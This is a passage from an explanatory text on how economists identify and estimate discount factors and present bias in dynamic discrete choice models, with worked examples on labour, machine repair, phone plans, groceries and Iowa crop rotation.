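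These are cases of a property called finite dependence. Suppose two people are in the same state, and one chooses k while the other chooses K. Finite dependence means that if both then choose K for ρ periods, they end up with the same chances of being in each state. When this holds in both states that the restriction compares, the series stops after ρ terms, and at most ρ values of γ can fit. If ρ is 1, the answer is unique. For example, suppose that each year out of work always lowered a woman's experience by one level. After two years out, any learning worker would be a novice, whatever she had done in the year before those two, so at most two values of γ would fit.

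In the actual labour example, a woman who stays out keeps her level half the time, so the effect of this year's choice fades but never disappears. The answer is unique here because all the terms have the same sign. Working adds more to a learning worker's experience than to a novice's, and a woman with more experience now can expect a larger gain from being free to work after any number of years out. An observer can check the signs from the data before estimating anything.

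### A last period, seen or unseen

Time can be the excluded variable. If an action has the same reward in every period but there is a final period, changes in behaviour as it approaches reflect how much the person cares about the future.

Ana's choices on both days implied only that the reward of exercise was −0.50 − γ. Suppose the observer also sees her on a last day, when her only options are exercise and rest. Exercising that day can't benefit her later, so if she exercises 27 percent of the time, the reward of exercise must be −1. If it was the same on the first day, γ is 0.5.

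Abbring and Daljord prove a general version. Comparing the last period with the one before it gives a linear equation in γ, which has a single solution as long as either behaviour or what is at stake differs between the two periods. Comparing the last period with one three periods earlier can leave up to three possible values of γ. The argument assumes that rewards stay the same, which may be least plausible at the end. People may enjoy a last visit to the gym more than an ordinary one, or they may already have stopped trying.

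Until recently, this argument generally required data that include the last period. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, show that a few consecutive dates can be enough, even if the observer knows nothing about what comes after them. Their example is a firm that decides whether to repair a machine, which is either in good condition or worn. If the firm does nothing, the machine will be worn next period with probability 0.25 if it is good now and 0.75 if it is worn now. A repair lowers both probabilities by 0.20. The firm's behaviour on three dates is:

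| Date | Repairs when good | Repairs when worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

The repair rate is rising, and since neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities change, the reason must be that a worn machine is becoming a bigger handicap. Let w₂ be the value of having a worn machine instead of a good one at date 2, minus the same quantity at date 3. Let w₃ be the corresponding change from date 3 to date 4. For a machine in good condition, subtracting the log-odds of repair at each date from those at the date before removes the reward:

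−0.1057 = γ × (−0.20) × w₂

−0.3051 = γ × (−0.20) × w₃

With only the first of these equations, any γ would fit, because the observer could adjust w₂ to match. The third date supplies the second equation and also a link between the two unknown changes:

w₂ = −0.1021 + γ × 0.50 × w₃

The −0.1021 comes from the repair rates on dates 2 and 3. It is the change in how much more the firm gains from being free to repair a worn machine than a good one. The 0.50 is the amount by which wear now raises the chance of wear next period if the firm does nothing. Putting the link into the first equation and using the second to replace w₃ leaves

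−0.1057 = γ × [(−0.20) × (−0.1021) + 0.50 × (−0.3051)] = γ × (−0.1321)

so γ is 0.80. The value of the machine after the third date has dropped out.

With more states, the observer may need more dates, and if behaviour doesn't change over time, no number of dates will help. Liu and Lin's simulations also suggest that the method needs a lot of data. They simulated seven dates of choices in models with four states and a true γ of 0.80. In the hardest design, where choices carried little information about discounting, the typical 95 percent confidence set from 10,000 histories covered the whole range of γ they searched. With a million histories, it was still 0.74 wide. When each history carried ten times as much information, the typical error with a million histories was about 0.06.

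### Options that may disappear

So far, the excluded variable has changed where a person is likely to end up or how much time is left. It can also change which options they will have. Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, considers people who may lose an option next period. A worker may not get a job offer, a shop may run out of a product, or a strike may delay the delivery of a new bus engine.

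Suppose a woman who stays out of work this year can return next year only if she gets an offer. The chance of getting none is normally 0.1, but it is 0.5 when employers have announced a hiring freeze for next year. Half the women who get an offer take it, so getting no offer lowers a woman's expected reward by −ln 0.5, or 0.69 units. The freeze raises the chance of getting no offer by 0.4, so it lowers the expected future reward from staying out this year by 0.4 × 0.69, or 0.28, before discounting. If the log-odds of staying out this year are 0.22 lower when a freeze is coming, the discount factor γ is 0.22 / 0.28, or about 0.8.

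This equation is linear, so it has only one solution, and it doesn't require any action's reward to be zero. The two situations lead to the same states with the same probabilities, and everything except the risk of losing the option cancels. When only one action carries the risk, Schneider simplifies further by treating the other action as equally likely in both situations. This is a mistake, because if fewer women stay out, more must work. Here it would roughly halve the estimate of γ. Using the log-odds, as above, avoids the problem.

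The freeze must also be temporary. If two groups of women always face different chances of an offer, their whole futures differ in ways the observer can't measure, and those differences don't cancel out. A programme that helps a random group of job seekers for a few months is better, as long as the data cover its last period and the one after. The observer also needs to know or infer who had an offer, because otherwise a woman who had no offer looks the same as one who chose to stay at home.

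### Which false assumptions the data can expose

Once an analyst adds an exclusion restriction, the model can fail to fit. Suppose the analyst in the labour example wrongly assumes that work has the same reward for learning and seasoned workers. Seasoned workers' log-odds of working are 0.65 higher than learning workers', but working improves their prospects less, so every positive γ predicts a difference in the wrong direction. No γ fits, so the analyst knows that something is wrong. In a model with only two states and two actions, equal rewards imply equal behaviour at every γ, so any real difference in behaviour refutes the assumption.

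Software can hide such a failure, because many estimation programs search only between 0 and 1 and return the best value in that range even if it fits badly. Abbring and Daljord point out that the moment condition doesn't need those limits. An analyst can solve it over a wider range and then test whether the solution lies between 0 and 1. If it clearly doesn't, at least one assumption is false, though the test doesn't show which one.

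If a restriction is false but some γ still satisfies it, the analyst can't detect the error from the data. Suppose the analyst wrongly assumed that learning workers get zero reward from work itself. Their inferred reward is zero at a γ of about 0.4, so the analyst would report half the true γ with a perfect fit.

The estimate of γ also depends on assumptions about the shape of the noise and the reward of the reference action, and choice data still can't check either one. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the analyst assumes almost nothing about the noise, every γ between 0 and 1 fits the choices again, even with a specific formula for the rewards. The reference action's reward can be any constant without affecting the estimate, but if it varies between states, the analyst must know how. In the labour example, setting it to zero in all three states supplies three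 of the four restrictions that determine γ. Hao and colleagues show that other assumptions about how rewards vary can replace this convention, and can sometimes determine γ even when the rewards remain unknown.

### From a candidate variable to an estimate

An analyst who thinks some variable might separate γ from rewards can proceed in five steps.

1. Name the variable, the action and the two states. "Work has the same reward for novices and learning workers" is specific enough to put into the equation. "Experience matters mainly for the future" is not.

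2. Defend the exclusion with evidence from outside the choice data, such as pay records or the rules of a loyalty scheme. Look for ways in which the future could leak into the present. A driver one purchase away from a gift may enjoy that purchase more, for instance, and the equation would count this as patience. Then find out how much a small error would matter. In the labour example, if learning workers really liked work 0.1 units more than novices did, the same percentages would imply a γ of 0.72. If they liked it 0.1 less, γ would be 0.87. A reward of 0.1 changes a 50 percent choice by only two or three percentage points, so even a careful defence may leave this much doubt.

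3. Check the rank condition. Compute c₁ from the choice and transition probabilities, and compare it with its sampling error. If it is close to zero, look at the next few terms. If they are small as well, choose another pair of states.

4. Plot both sides of the moment condition over a grid of γ, for example from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Each point requires only the values from step 2 of the recipe, so this is quick. The plot will reveal whether the curves cross once, more than once or not at all, and whether they run so close together that a wide range of γ fits almost equally well.

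5. Test the result with a second restriction. A variable that doesn't affect rewards usually supplies several pairs of states, and rival prices supply 3,400 in the margarine model. The true γ must satisfy every valid restriction, so if two of them share no solution, allowing for sampling error, at least one assumption is false. A present-biased person has two discount parameters, so the second restriction is then necessary just to estimate them.

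A second restriction can also eliminate false solutions, but sampling error may prevent this. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one condition holds at discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other at 0.07 and 0.90, so only the true value, 0.90, satisfies both. They added noise to the choice probabilities, too little to change them at two decimal places. The solutions moved to 0.16 and 0.91 for one condition and to 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. The closest pair was now 0.16 and 0.25, which would suggest that these people are very impatient.

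Abbring and Daljord therefore recommend reporting every γ at which the conditions hold to within sampling error. In this example, those values form two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. The analyst can then use the recipe to compute the rewards for each γ in both ranges, along with any predictions that depend on those rewards. Solving for γ first also means that its estimate doesn't depend on the formula for rewards that joint estimation usually assumes for convenience.

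## Discount factors estimated from field data

Economists have estimated discount factors from phone calls, grocery shopping, crop planting and other everyday decisions. Most of the estimates are lower than the values researchers usually assume. Many are also too imprecise to show much about how people value anything a year away.

### Phone minutes that run out

In November 2004, a Chinese phone company began offering monthly plans to customers who had been paying by the minute. *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies* (Yao, Mela and colleagues, 2012) used this change to estimate γ. The main sample is 284 customers who chose to pay 98 yuan (about $14) a month for 450 minutes, plus 0.40 yuan for each extra minute. Unused minutes expired at the end of the month.

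When customers pay by the minute, a call today has no effect on the price of a call next week, so their usage shows how much they value calls. The same is true of the last six days of a month on the new plan, because the allowance is about to reset. Earlier in the month, a call that is free today may lead to charges later, so customers have to think ahead.

Suppose using a minute now creates a 50 percent chance of having to pay for an extra minute next week, so that the expected charge is 0.20 yuan. Someone who doesn't discount would skip any call worth less than 0.20 yuan a minute, while someone with a weekly γ of 0.9 would make calls worth as little as 0.18. The observer already knows what calls are worth to these customers, and so can infer γ from the point at which they start skipping calls. Because minutes are continuous, the observer gets an equation that is linear in γ and has only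 one solution.

Yao and colleagues estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.90, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97. At 0.90, a one-minute call at the start of the month is worth as much as a call of one minute and 34 seconds at the end. At 0.995, a common assumption, the later call would need to be only about a second longer. When they left out all the periods in which calls had no later consequences, the estimate was 0.95 with a standard error of 0.52, too imprecise to rule out either 0 or 1.

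When they fixed γ at 0.995, the estimated price sensitivity fell by 16 percent. The customers saved fewer minutes for later than patient customers would have, so a high γ could fit their behaviour only if they didn't much mind paying the charges. This again confuses impatience with indifference, and here it would have cost the company money. With γ at 0.995, the best plan appears to be 325 minutes and then 0.38 yuan a minute. With the estimated γ, it is 400 minutes and then 0.36 yuan a minute, which would raise revenue by 1.11 percent, compared with 0.27 percent for the other plan.

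The study's weakest point is its sample. The company chose at random which customers to approach, but the customers decided whether to switch, and people who accept a monthly allowance may differ from those who don't. A group on a larger plan had a similar γ of 0.88, but they had also chosen to switch. The method also assumes that people keep track of their minutes, and someone who lost count would look impatient.

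### Bonuses, drug prices, textbooks and solar panels

Abbring and Daljord describe several other studies that use similar reasoning. Chung and colleagues (2014) applied the idea from the phone study to sales staff who earn bonuses for meeting quotas. Just before a deadline, extra effort can no longer help with later sales towards the same quota, so it shows how staff weigh effort against pay. γ can then be estimated from their effort earlier in the period. This method would fail if staff could meet a quota by bringing forward sales from the next period, because their choices on the last day would then affect that period too.

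A 2015 study by Finkelstein and colleagues used the "coverage gap" in Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme for older people. In their data, patients paid 25 percent of the price of their drugs while the total price for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full price between $2,510 and $5,726.

Suppose a patient's total reaches $2,410 in November, which leaves $100 at the lower rate. She is considering a $100 drug, and she knows she will need another $100 of drugs in December. If she buys the first drug, she pays $25 now, but her December drugs will cost her $100 instead of $25. The full cost of buying now is therefore $25 plus γ × $75. With a γ of 0 she acts as though the drug costs $25, and with a monthly γ of 0.9 as though it costs $92.50. Patients who cut back before they reach the gap must be giving some weight to the future.

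The exclusion restriction here is that a drug is worth the same to patients at different levels of spending. This is doubtful, because patients who have spent more by November are probably sicker and may need the drug more.

Chevalier and Goolsbee (2009) studied students' demand for textbooks. The expected resale price affects what a student gets back later and is assumed not to affect what the book is worth while the student is using it. That assumption could fail if books with low resale prices are also out of date. De Groote and Verboven (2019) studied solar panels, using regulation that changed households' future expenses but not their current ones. Their estimate of the discount factor γ assumes that households expected the future payments to arrive, since doubts about a subsidy would lower the estimate.

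Hao and colleagues list the sales and solar studies among those that estimated γ below the usual range of 0.9 to 0.99. The textbook study also found that buyers looked ahead but were less patient than most earlier work had assumed.

### Rival prices in the supermarket

The phone study depended on a company changing its prices in an unusual way, but supermarket prices change every week. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, estimated γ for eight kinds of groceries and toiletries from household purchases between 2004 and 2007. The range Lau cites, from mayonnaise to peanut butter, comes from this study.

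Like the earlier margarine model, theirs includes brand loyalty and treats rival brands' prices as the excluded variable. Take a household that last bought Promise margarine and is deciding whether to buy Shedd's or no margarine this week. If Promise is cheap and likely to stay cheap, this is a bad time to get used to Shedd's, so a forward-looking household will be less likely to choose Shedd's over nothing. In the model, Promise's price doesn't change those odds for a household with a γ of 0.

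The table gives two estimates of the weekly discount factor for each product, with standard errors in brackets. Products are ordered by the first estimate. Kong and colleagues obtained the first estimate by letting the reward from a brand vary freely with its own price and the household's loyalty, and the second by assuming a formula for that reward.

| Product | γ, rewards left free | γ, rewards from a formula |
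|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise | 0.357 (0.201) | 0.867 (0.057) |
| Toothbrushes | 0.542 (0.234) | 0.671 (0.238) |
| Deodorant | 0.588 (0.158) | 0.981 (0.077) |
| Coffee | 0.691 (0.183) | 0.799 (0.167) |
| Yogurt | 0.956 (0.129) | 0.380 (0.127) |
| Margarine | 0.979 (0.127) | 0.874 (0.062) |
| Spaghetti sauce | 0.982 (0.099) | 0.888 (0.077) |
| Peanut butter | 0.999 (0.115) | 0.845 (0.113) |

Every estimate except the first for mayonnaise is significantly above zero, so shoppers seem to look ahead at least a little. This affects predictions of how they respond to permanent price changes. For margarine, the model with the estimated γ implies a response to a brand's own price up to 25 percent larger than with γ fixed at zero.

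But the evidence that shoppers look ahead depends on the model's assumption that the random influences on each option are independent. A household needs margarine in some weeks and not in others. In a week when it does, a sale on Promise will make it less likely to buy Shedd's but no more likely to go without margarine. The odds of buying Shedd's rather than nothing will fall even if the household never thinks ahead, and an analyst using this method could mistake the fall for evidence of patience. Storage could also mislead the analyst, because the model includes the last brand a household bought but not how much margarine it has left.

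No second study has checked the margarine result. Abbring and colleagues also applied their methods to margarine, but they withheld their estimates because they no longer had access to the data.

### When a formula supplies the answer

Both columns of the table are based on the same purchases, but the second uses a formula in which the reward from a brand is a fixed taste for it, minus a constant times its price, plus a bonus if the household bought it last time. With this formula, the estimated discount factor for yogurt falls from 0.956 to 0.380, and the one for deodorant rises from 0.588 to 0.981. Kong and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the two methods agree for deodorant, mayonnaise and yogurt, and they suggest that the formula may be wrong for these products. Most of the standard errors are smaller with the formula, but they are calculated as if the formula were right, so they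 leave out what may be the largest source of uncertainty.

Komarova and colleagues proved in 2018 that if rewards are a known function of a few unknown coefficients, an analyst may be able to identify γ without an exclusion restriction, because the formula itself restricts the rewards. In the labour example, work has three unknown rewards, one for each level of experience. A straight line has only two coefficients, so assuming the rewards lie on one adds one equation, which sets the two steps in reward equal. With 100 rewards and five coefficients, the formula would add 95 equations.

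Those equations can determine γ very precisely, but few have any justification beyond convenience. The equal-steps assumption, for instance, was false and made the women appear to ignore the future. Hao and colleagues object that economic theory doesn't generally imply a linear formula. They make the same objection to another common approach, which requires an action that ends the decision problem. Bajari and colleagues used such an action in a 2016 model with a last period. Closing a business might qualify, but people who shop or exercise have no equivalent.

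### Rewards with a known shape

Theory often implies something about the shape of a reward. For example, a farmer's profit shouldn't fall when the price of the crop rises. Hao and colleagues show that assumptions like this can narrow down the discount factor γ without a formula for the reward.

Suppose that the analyst in the labour example is willing to assume only that experience never makes work less rewarding. For any γ, the recipe gives the reward of work for learning workers minus the reward for novices. This difference is a fraction with γ in its denominator. Multiplying it by (1 − γ/2)², which is always positive, removes the denominator, and the assumption becomes

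0.491 − 0.738γ + 0.155γ² ≥ 0

The left side is positive when γ is 0 and reaches zero at 0.80. An analyst who knows only the direction of the effect can therefore rule out every γ above 0.80. If the analyst also knew that the two rewards were equal, the inequality would become an equation, and 0.80 would be its only solution below 1.

Assuming concavity, meaning that each step up adds no more than the one before, also gives polynomial inequalities. This assumption is false in the labour example, where the true steps are 0 and 1. No γ satisfies the inequalities there, so the analyst would at least find out that something was wrong.

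Other assumptions about shape give equations. If a firm earns the same margin on every customer and pays a fixed cost, going from 1,000 to 2,000 customers raises its profit by as much as going from 2,000 to 3,000, whatever the margin and fixed cost are. This gives a polynomial equation in γ with only a few solutions. Inequalities usually leave a range of values for γ, but the range can be narrow. In one of Hao and colleagues' numerical examples, where the true value is 0.95, several inequalities together place γ between 0.939 and 0.972.

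### Corn after corn in Iowa

Hao and colleagues tried this on real data from Story County, Iowa, where farmers choose each year between corn and soybeans. Soybeans add nitrogen to the soil, which helps the next crop, so a farmer who plants corn two years in a row gives up some future yield for revenue now. Satellite images show which crop grew on each of 583,390 small plots from 2012 to 2023.

Hao and colleagues sorted the plots into three types by how their owners behave. The useful results come from the "partial rotators", about a third of the total. These farmers almost always plant corn after soybeans, but after corn they plant corn again only about 40 percent of the time. Hao and colleagues also classed each year as low, medium or high by how profitable a second year of corn was likely to be, given crop and fertiliser prices. They assumed that the current reward from a second year of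 corn doesn't fall as its profitability rises.

| Profitability of a second year of corn | Share planting corn after corn | Future loss from corn, before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 38.5% | 3.77 |
| Medium | 43.1% | 3.55 |
| High | 41.6% | 3.64 |

The last column, calculated from the published probabilities, shows how much less a field is worth next year if the farmer plants corn now instead of soybeans. The current reward from corn is the log-odds of planting it plus γ times this loss.

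Between low and medium years, the log-odds of corn rise by 0.19 and the loss shrinks by 0.22. The reward therefore changes by 0.19 − 0.22γ, which is negative if γ is above about 0.86. The smaller future loss alone would have led very patient farmers to increase their corn planting by more than this. Between medium and high years, the log-odds fall by 0.061 and the loss grows by 0.085. The reward changes by −0.061 + 0.085γ, which is negative if γ is below about 0.72. Very impatient farmers would have given the larger loss little weight, so they would have had no reason to plant less corn when it paid better. With unrounded probabilities, Hao and colleagues find that γ is between 0.681 and 0.848 a year.

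These limits are much less secure than the number of plots suggests. All the plots share the same twelve years of prices, and the losses depend on how often farmers plant soybeans twice in a row, which they hardly ever do. In low years, partial rotators do so 0.5 percent of the time. If the share were 1 percent, the same calculation would put γ between about 0.88 and 1.

Farmers' expectations are another weak point. Hao and colleagues estimate the chance of moving from one kind of year to another from only 16 annual changes, so they smooth the estimates by adding half an observation to each possible change. Without this adjustment, the range becomes 0.459 to 0.629, which doesn't overlap with the original. Two other ways of sorting the plots give ranges that start at 0. No γ satisfies the assumption for the farmers who nearly always rotate, who make up about half the total.

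### The estimates on an annual scale

Small differences in a weekly γ compound into large ones over 52 weeks, so the table below converts some of the estimates to yearly discount factors. "Almost 0" means less than 0.00001. The intervals for groceries are 1.96 standard errors either side of the weekly estimate.

| Decision | Study | Estimate of γ | Annual γ | 95 percent interval, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
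| Phone minutes | Yao and colleagues | 0.90 a week | 0.004 | almost 0 to 0.21 |
| Margarine, rewards left free | Kong and colleagues | 0.979 a week | 0.33 | almost 0 to above 1 |
| Margarine, formula | Kong and colleagues | 0.874 a week | 0.0009 | almost 0 to 0.79 |
| Peanut butter, rewards left free | Kong and colleagues | 0.999 a week | 0.95 | almost 0 to above 1 |
| Corn after corn | Hao and colleagues | 0.681 to 0.848 a year | 0.68 to 0.85 | none given |

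Even the conventional weekly discount factor of 0.995 compounds to only 0.77 a year, well below the 0.9 or more that economists usually assume for annual data. The conversion is easy to get wrong. Kong and colleagues equate a weekly γ of 0.9 with an annual interest rate of 238 percent, but the correct figure is almost 24,000 percent.

The two weekly discount factors estimated from margarine data look similar, but compounded over a year, one reduces a reward's weight to a third and the other to less than a thousandth. The interval around the first estimate covers everything from ignoring next year completely to caring about it more than this year. The margarine data are therefore evidence that shoppers don't ignore next week, but they don't show how much shoppers value next year.

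The lower estimate makes more sense as the weight shoppers give to the later effects of buying one brand instead of another than as a discount factor for all their decisions. People who gave next year less than a thousandth of the weight of today would never save for retirement or train for a job, and many margarine buyers presumably do both. The later effects of a brand choice are small, and shoppers who rarely think about them will look impatient whatever their pure time preference.

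Compounding also assumes that people discount the fortieth week as steeply as the first. The phone data cover only trade-offs within a month, so the implied one-month weight of about 0.64 is much better supported than the annual figure of 0.004.

### One discount factor or several

Abbring and Daljord conclude that researchers should infer γ in the context where they plan to use it, because estimates vary a lot between contexts and populations. But the studies also differ in their subjects, methods and lengths of delay, and sampling error adds to the variation, so different estimates don't necessarily mean that each person has a different discount factor for each part of life.

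Groceries are a good place to look for real differences, because the method and the years are the same for all eight products. The estimates with free rewards range from 0.357 to 0.999, but a weekly γ of 0.88 is within two standard errors of all of them except mayonnaise's, and of every estimate from the formula except yogurt's. If people were less patient about mayonnaise, its estimate should stand out in both columns, but with the formula it is 0.867, close to the rest. The exceptions probably reflect errors in the models more than time preference. Kong and colleagues also warn against reading much into the differences, because most households don't buy all eight products, so each estimate describes a different group of people.

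The gap between phone calls and crops is harder to explain away. The Iowa range is equivalent to a weekly discount factor of 0.993 to 0.997, while the top of the interval for phone customers is 0.97. Perhaps people are more patient about business than about phone calls, or perhaps farmers are more patient people. Farmers may also be able to borrow against next year's harvest. The very different delays could also contribute to the gap. People who discount the next few weeks steeply and later periods less will look impatient in weekly data and patient in annual data, even without a separate γ for each domain. Yao and colleagues tested for this kind of extra discounting and found no strong support for it, though they had only a month of detailed data.

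To separate these explanations, researchers would need to observe the same people in two domains with similar delays. None of these studies does that, so whether people have one discount factor or many remains open.

Using an estimate from another domain is therefore very risky. Suppose software observes a person who exercises half the time. Exercise has a reward of −1 today and a single benefit six months later, and the software must infer the size of that benefit. Since the person is indifferent on average, the discounted benefit must be 1. With the γ from the phone study, a benefit six months away counts for about 6 percent of its value, so it must be worth about 15. With the γ from Iowa, it counts for 83 to 92 percent, so it must be worth between 1.1 and 1.2.

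Both answers fit the exercise log perfectly. But if a new programme made the benefit immediate, the person would almost always exercise under the first answer, and would exercise between 52 and 55 percent of the time under the second.

A borrowed estimate is safest when the people, the length of the delay and the type of consequence are similar in both settings. The type of consequence matters even in experiments, where Cohen and colleagues treat choices about dated payments separately from choices about dated consumption or effort. If only a poor match is available, the software could run a sensitivity analysis and act only on conclusions that hold for every plausible γ. In the exercise example, making the benefit immediate would increase exercise for all the values of γ, but whether the increase would be large enough to notice depends on which value is used.

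## Present bias: two discount parameters instead of one

Researchers mainly use two formulas for people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and a larger k means more impatience. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the per-period discount factor γ and also multiplies every future reward by a present-bias parameter β, which is below one. The weights are 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. If β is 1, this reduces to ordinary exponential discounting.

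| Periods from now | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.85, γ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The next period has the same weight in all three columns, so we can't distinguish these people by their choices between now and the next period. By the tenth period, the largest weight is more than four times the smallest.

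People who discount in either of the new ways can change their minds just because time passes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone with a k of 1 a day who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. But when the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates a result from 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such a switch.

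### One gym, three kinds of planner

To predict behaviour, the observer therefore needs to know how people deal with their own changes of mind, as well as their rewards and discount weights.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. A person can buy a membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). A member can then exercise (reward −16) or go home (reward 0). Exercising brings a reward of 30 in the next period. Discounting is hyperbolic with k = 1, so the weights on successive periods are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

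Before the person buys a membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person is a member, exercise is immediate and its benefit is one period away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is now worse than going home.

A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they buy the membership and exercise. A naive person also buys it, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy a membership. All three have the same rewards and the same discount weights. If β is 0.5 and γ is 1, the quasi-hyperbolic formula values the plan at 6 before buying and −1 afterwards, which gives the same three behaviours.

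Suppose an observer knows the rewards but assumes exponential discounting. The resolute person's choices fit any γ above about 0.59, and the sophisticated person's fit any γ below that. No γ fits the naive person, who pays for a membership and gets nothing from it. An observer who also had to infer the rewards might conclude that this person enjoys buying memberships.

Skalse and Abate leave open which kind of planner best describes people. Resolute planners are awkward to model because their action in a given state can depend on how long ago they made their plan, so the recorded state has to include the time. Most economic work on present bias assumes people are sophisticated, naive or somewhere in between.

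### Why two periods reveal only a product

Adding β gives the observer another unknown. In their paper with the margarine model (dated 2020, published 2025), Abbring and colleagues prove that the earlier ambiguity carries over to sophisticated people, whose choices fit any pair of β and γ.

They therefore use two exclusion restrictions, each of which gives an equation like the one for γ alone. But two equations aren't enough if the problem lasts only two periods. In the first period, the person weights the next period by βγ relative to the present, and in the second there is no future to weight. Both equations therefore contain only the product βγ, so they can't distinguish a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.5 from a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.8, which both give 0.40.

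A third period can break the tie. The person now makes two kinds of comparison. In the first period, they compare the second period with the third at γ, because β applies equally to both. But they also know that when the second period arrives, they will make that comparison at βγ. If action k has the same reward in states a and b, the change in first-period log-odds between the two states is

L₁(a) − L₁(b) = βγ (A + βγB + γC)

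Choosing k instead of K changes the person's second-period gain from being free to choose. A is that change in state a minus that change in state b. C is the same difference for the third-period gain, given how the person actually behaves in the second period. B is the value C would have if the person always chose K in the second period, minus the actual C. The observer can compute all three from the choice and transition probabilities.

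Suppose a restriction on second-period rewards has already shown that βγ is 0.40, and that A is 0.50, B is −0.10 and C is 0.30. If the first-period log-odds differ by 0.244, then

0.244 = 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.04 + 0.30γ)

so γ is 0.50 and β is 0.80. If C were zero, γ would drop out of the equation and the data could not separate it from β.

Longer problems can have several solutions. If one restriction applies four periods before the last and the other five, up to 20 pairs of β and γ may fit. In a model without a last period, the limit is the square of the number of states, or 14,400 for the 120-state margarine model. These limits also require that the two equations have no common factor, a condition that fails when both contain only the product of β and γ.

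Another approach uses the data to determine the weight on each later period separately, without the formula for present bias. Abbring and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Daljord and others that this is possible in problems that one action can end for good.

### A million people and no clear answer

Even when a unique answer exists, an analyst may not be able to find it with real data. Abbring and colleagues simulated one million people choosing between two actions in each of three periods, in a model with six states. The true values were 0.80 for β and 0.50 for γ. With the exact choice and transition probabilities, their method recovered both values.

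They then drew 100 datasets with ordinary sampling error. The estimates spread along the curve βγ = 0.40. The product was estimated much more precisely than either β or γ, so the data could show that people gave the next period a weight of about 0.40, but not whether this was because of present bias or ordinary discounting.

This is because γ appears without β only in the term γC, and C is small in this simulation. The published rewards and transition probabilities imply that C is about −0.07 for the two states whose first-period rewards are equal. If γ rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and β falls to keep βγ at 0.40, the predicted difference in log-odds changes by 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.07, or about 0.003. With a million people spread evenly over the six states, the sampling error in that difference is about 0.008.

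C is small because the first choice only weakly affects where people are two periods later. A decision with more lasting effects would be more informative. But Abbring and colleagues report the same difficulty in their margarine application, despite its thousands of exclusion restrictions.

When they fitted an exponential model to data from the same simulated population, the estimated γ was 0.40. The true weights on the three periods are 1, 0.40 and 0.20, and the exponential model's are 1, 0.40 and 0.16. The two sets of weights differ only in the third period, which affects choices much less than the second. So the exponential model fits well and gives no obvious sign of present bias, although its γ is too low.

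Using that γ for longer delays could cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Suppose a person has a β of 0.7 and a γ of 0.95, and an analyst who studied only trade-offs between now and next period reports a γ of 0.665. Ten periods ahead, the true weight is 0.42 but the analyst's is 0.017, so the analyst would overestimate a reward at that delay about 25-fold.

### People who don't see it coming

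Abbring and colleagues' method depends on people being sophisticated, meaning they correctly foresee their present bias, because it uses their observed later choices as their earlier forecasts of those choices. Naive people's forecasts are wrong and don't appear in the data. Partly naive people expect to be present-biased later but underestimate the bias, so the observer needs a third parameter for the amount they expect.

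Fang and Wang (2015) tried to estimate all three parameters from women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. Like exercise, a mammogram has immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits, so present bias might explain why many women don't have one. They reported evidence of both present bias and naivety, and later researchers often cited their paper as showing that exclusion restrictions identify time preferences.

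In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed that Fang and Wang's main identification result does not establish that the parameters are identified. Fang and Wang's proof uses a system with more equations than unknowns, so if choice and transition probabilities were picked at random, almost certainly no parameters would satisfy all the equations. They argue that the true parameters must fit real data, and therefore no others can. But the theorem they use allows exceptions, and every dataset that the model can generate is one of them.

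In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, there are more equations than unknowns, but the unknowns still can't be determined. Three instruments each record the sum of the same two unknown numbers. Three random readings would almost never satisfy all three equations, but even when the readings agree, they determine only the sum. Counting equations therefore can't rule out that β and γ are also impossible to determine separately.

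This criticism leaves open whether the mammography data identify the parameters. Abbring and colleagues think their results confirm identification in a 2017 study of welfare benefits that built on Fang and Wang's reasoning, and possibly in the mammography model too. But their proof covers only sophisticated people, and their simulation suggests that separate estimates of β and γ deserve caution even when identification is proven.

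The best evidence on naive people comes from a different model. In *Identification Of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi study demand for insecticide-treated bed nets in a population that may contain several types of people, when the observer doesn't know who belongs to which. They give conditions under which the data determine how common each type is. According to Abbring and colleagues, this work uniquely identifies the time preferences of partly naive people in a three-period model with a particular set of exclusion restrictions. The result doesn't automatically extend to other restrictions or longer problems.

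### Preference reversals as evidence

Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers would do better to look directly for preference reversals, which distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience. In their example, which comes from the economist Richard Thaler, many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year.

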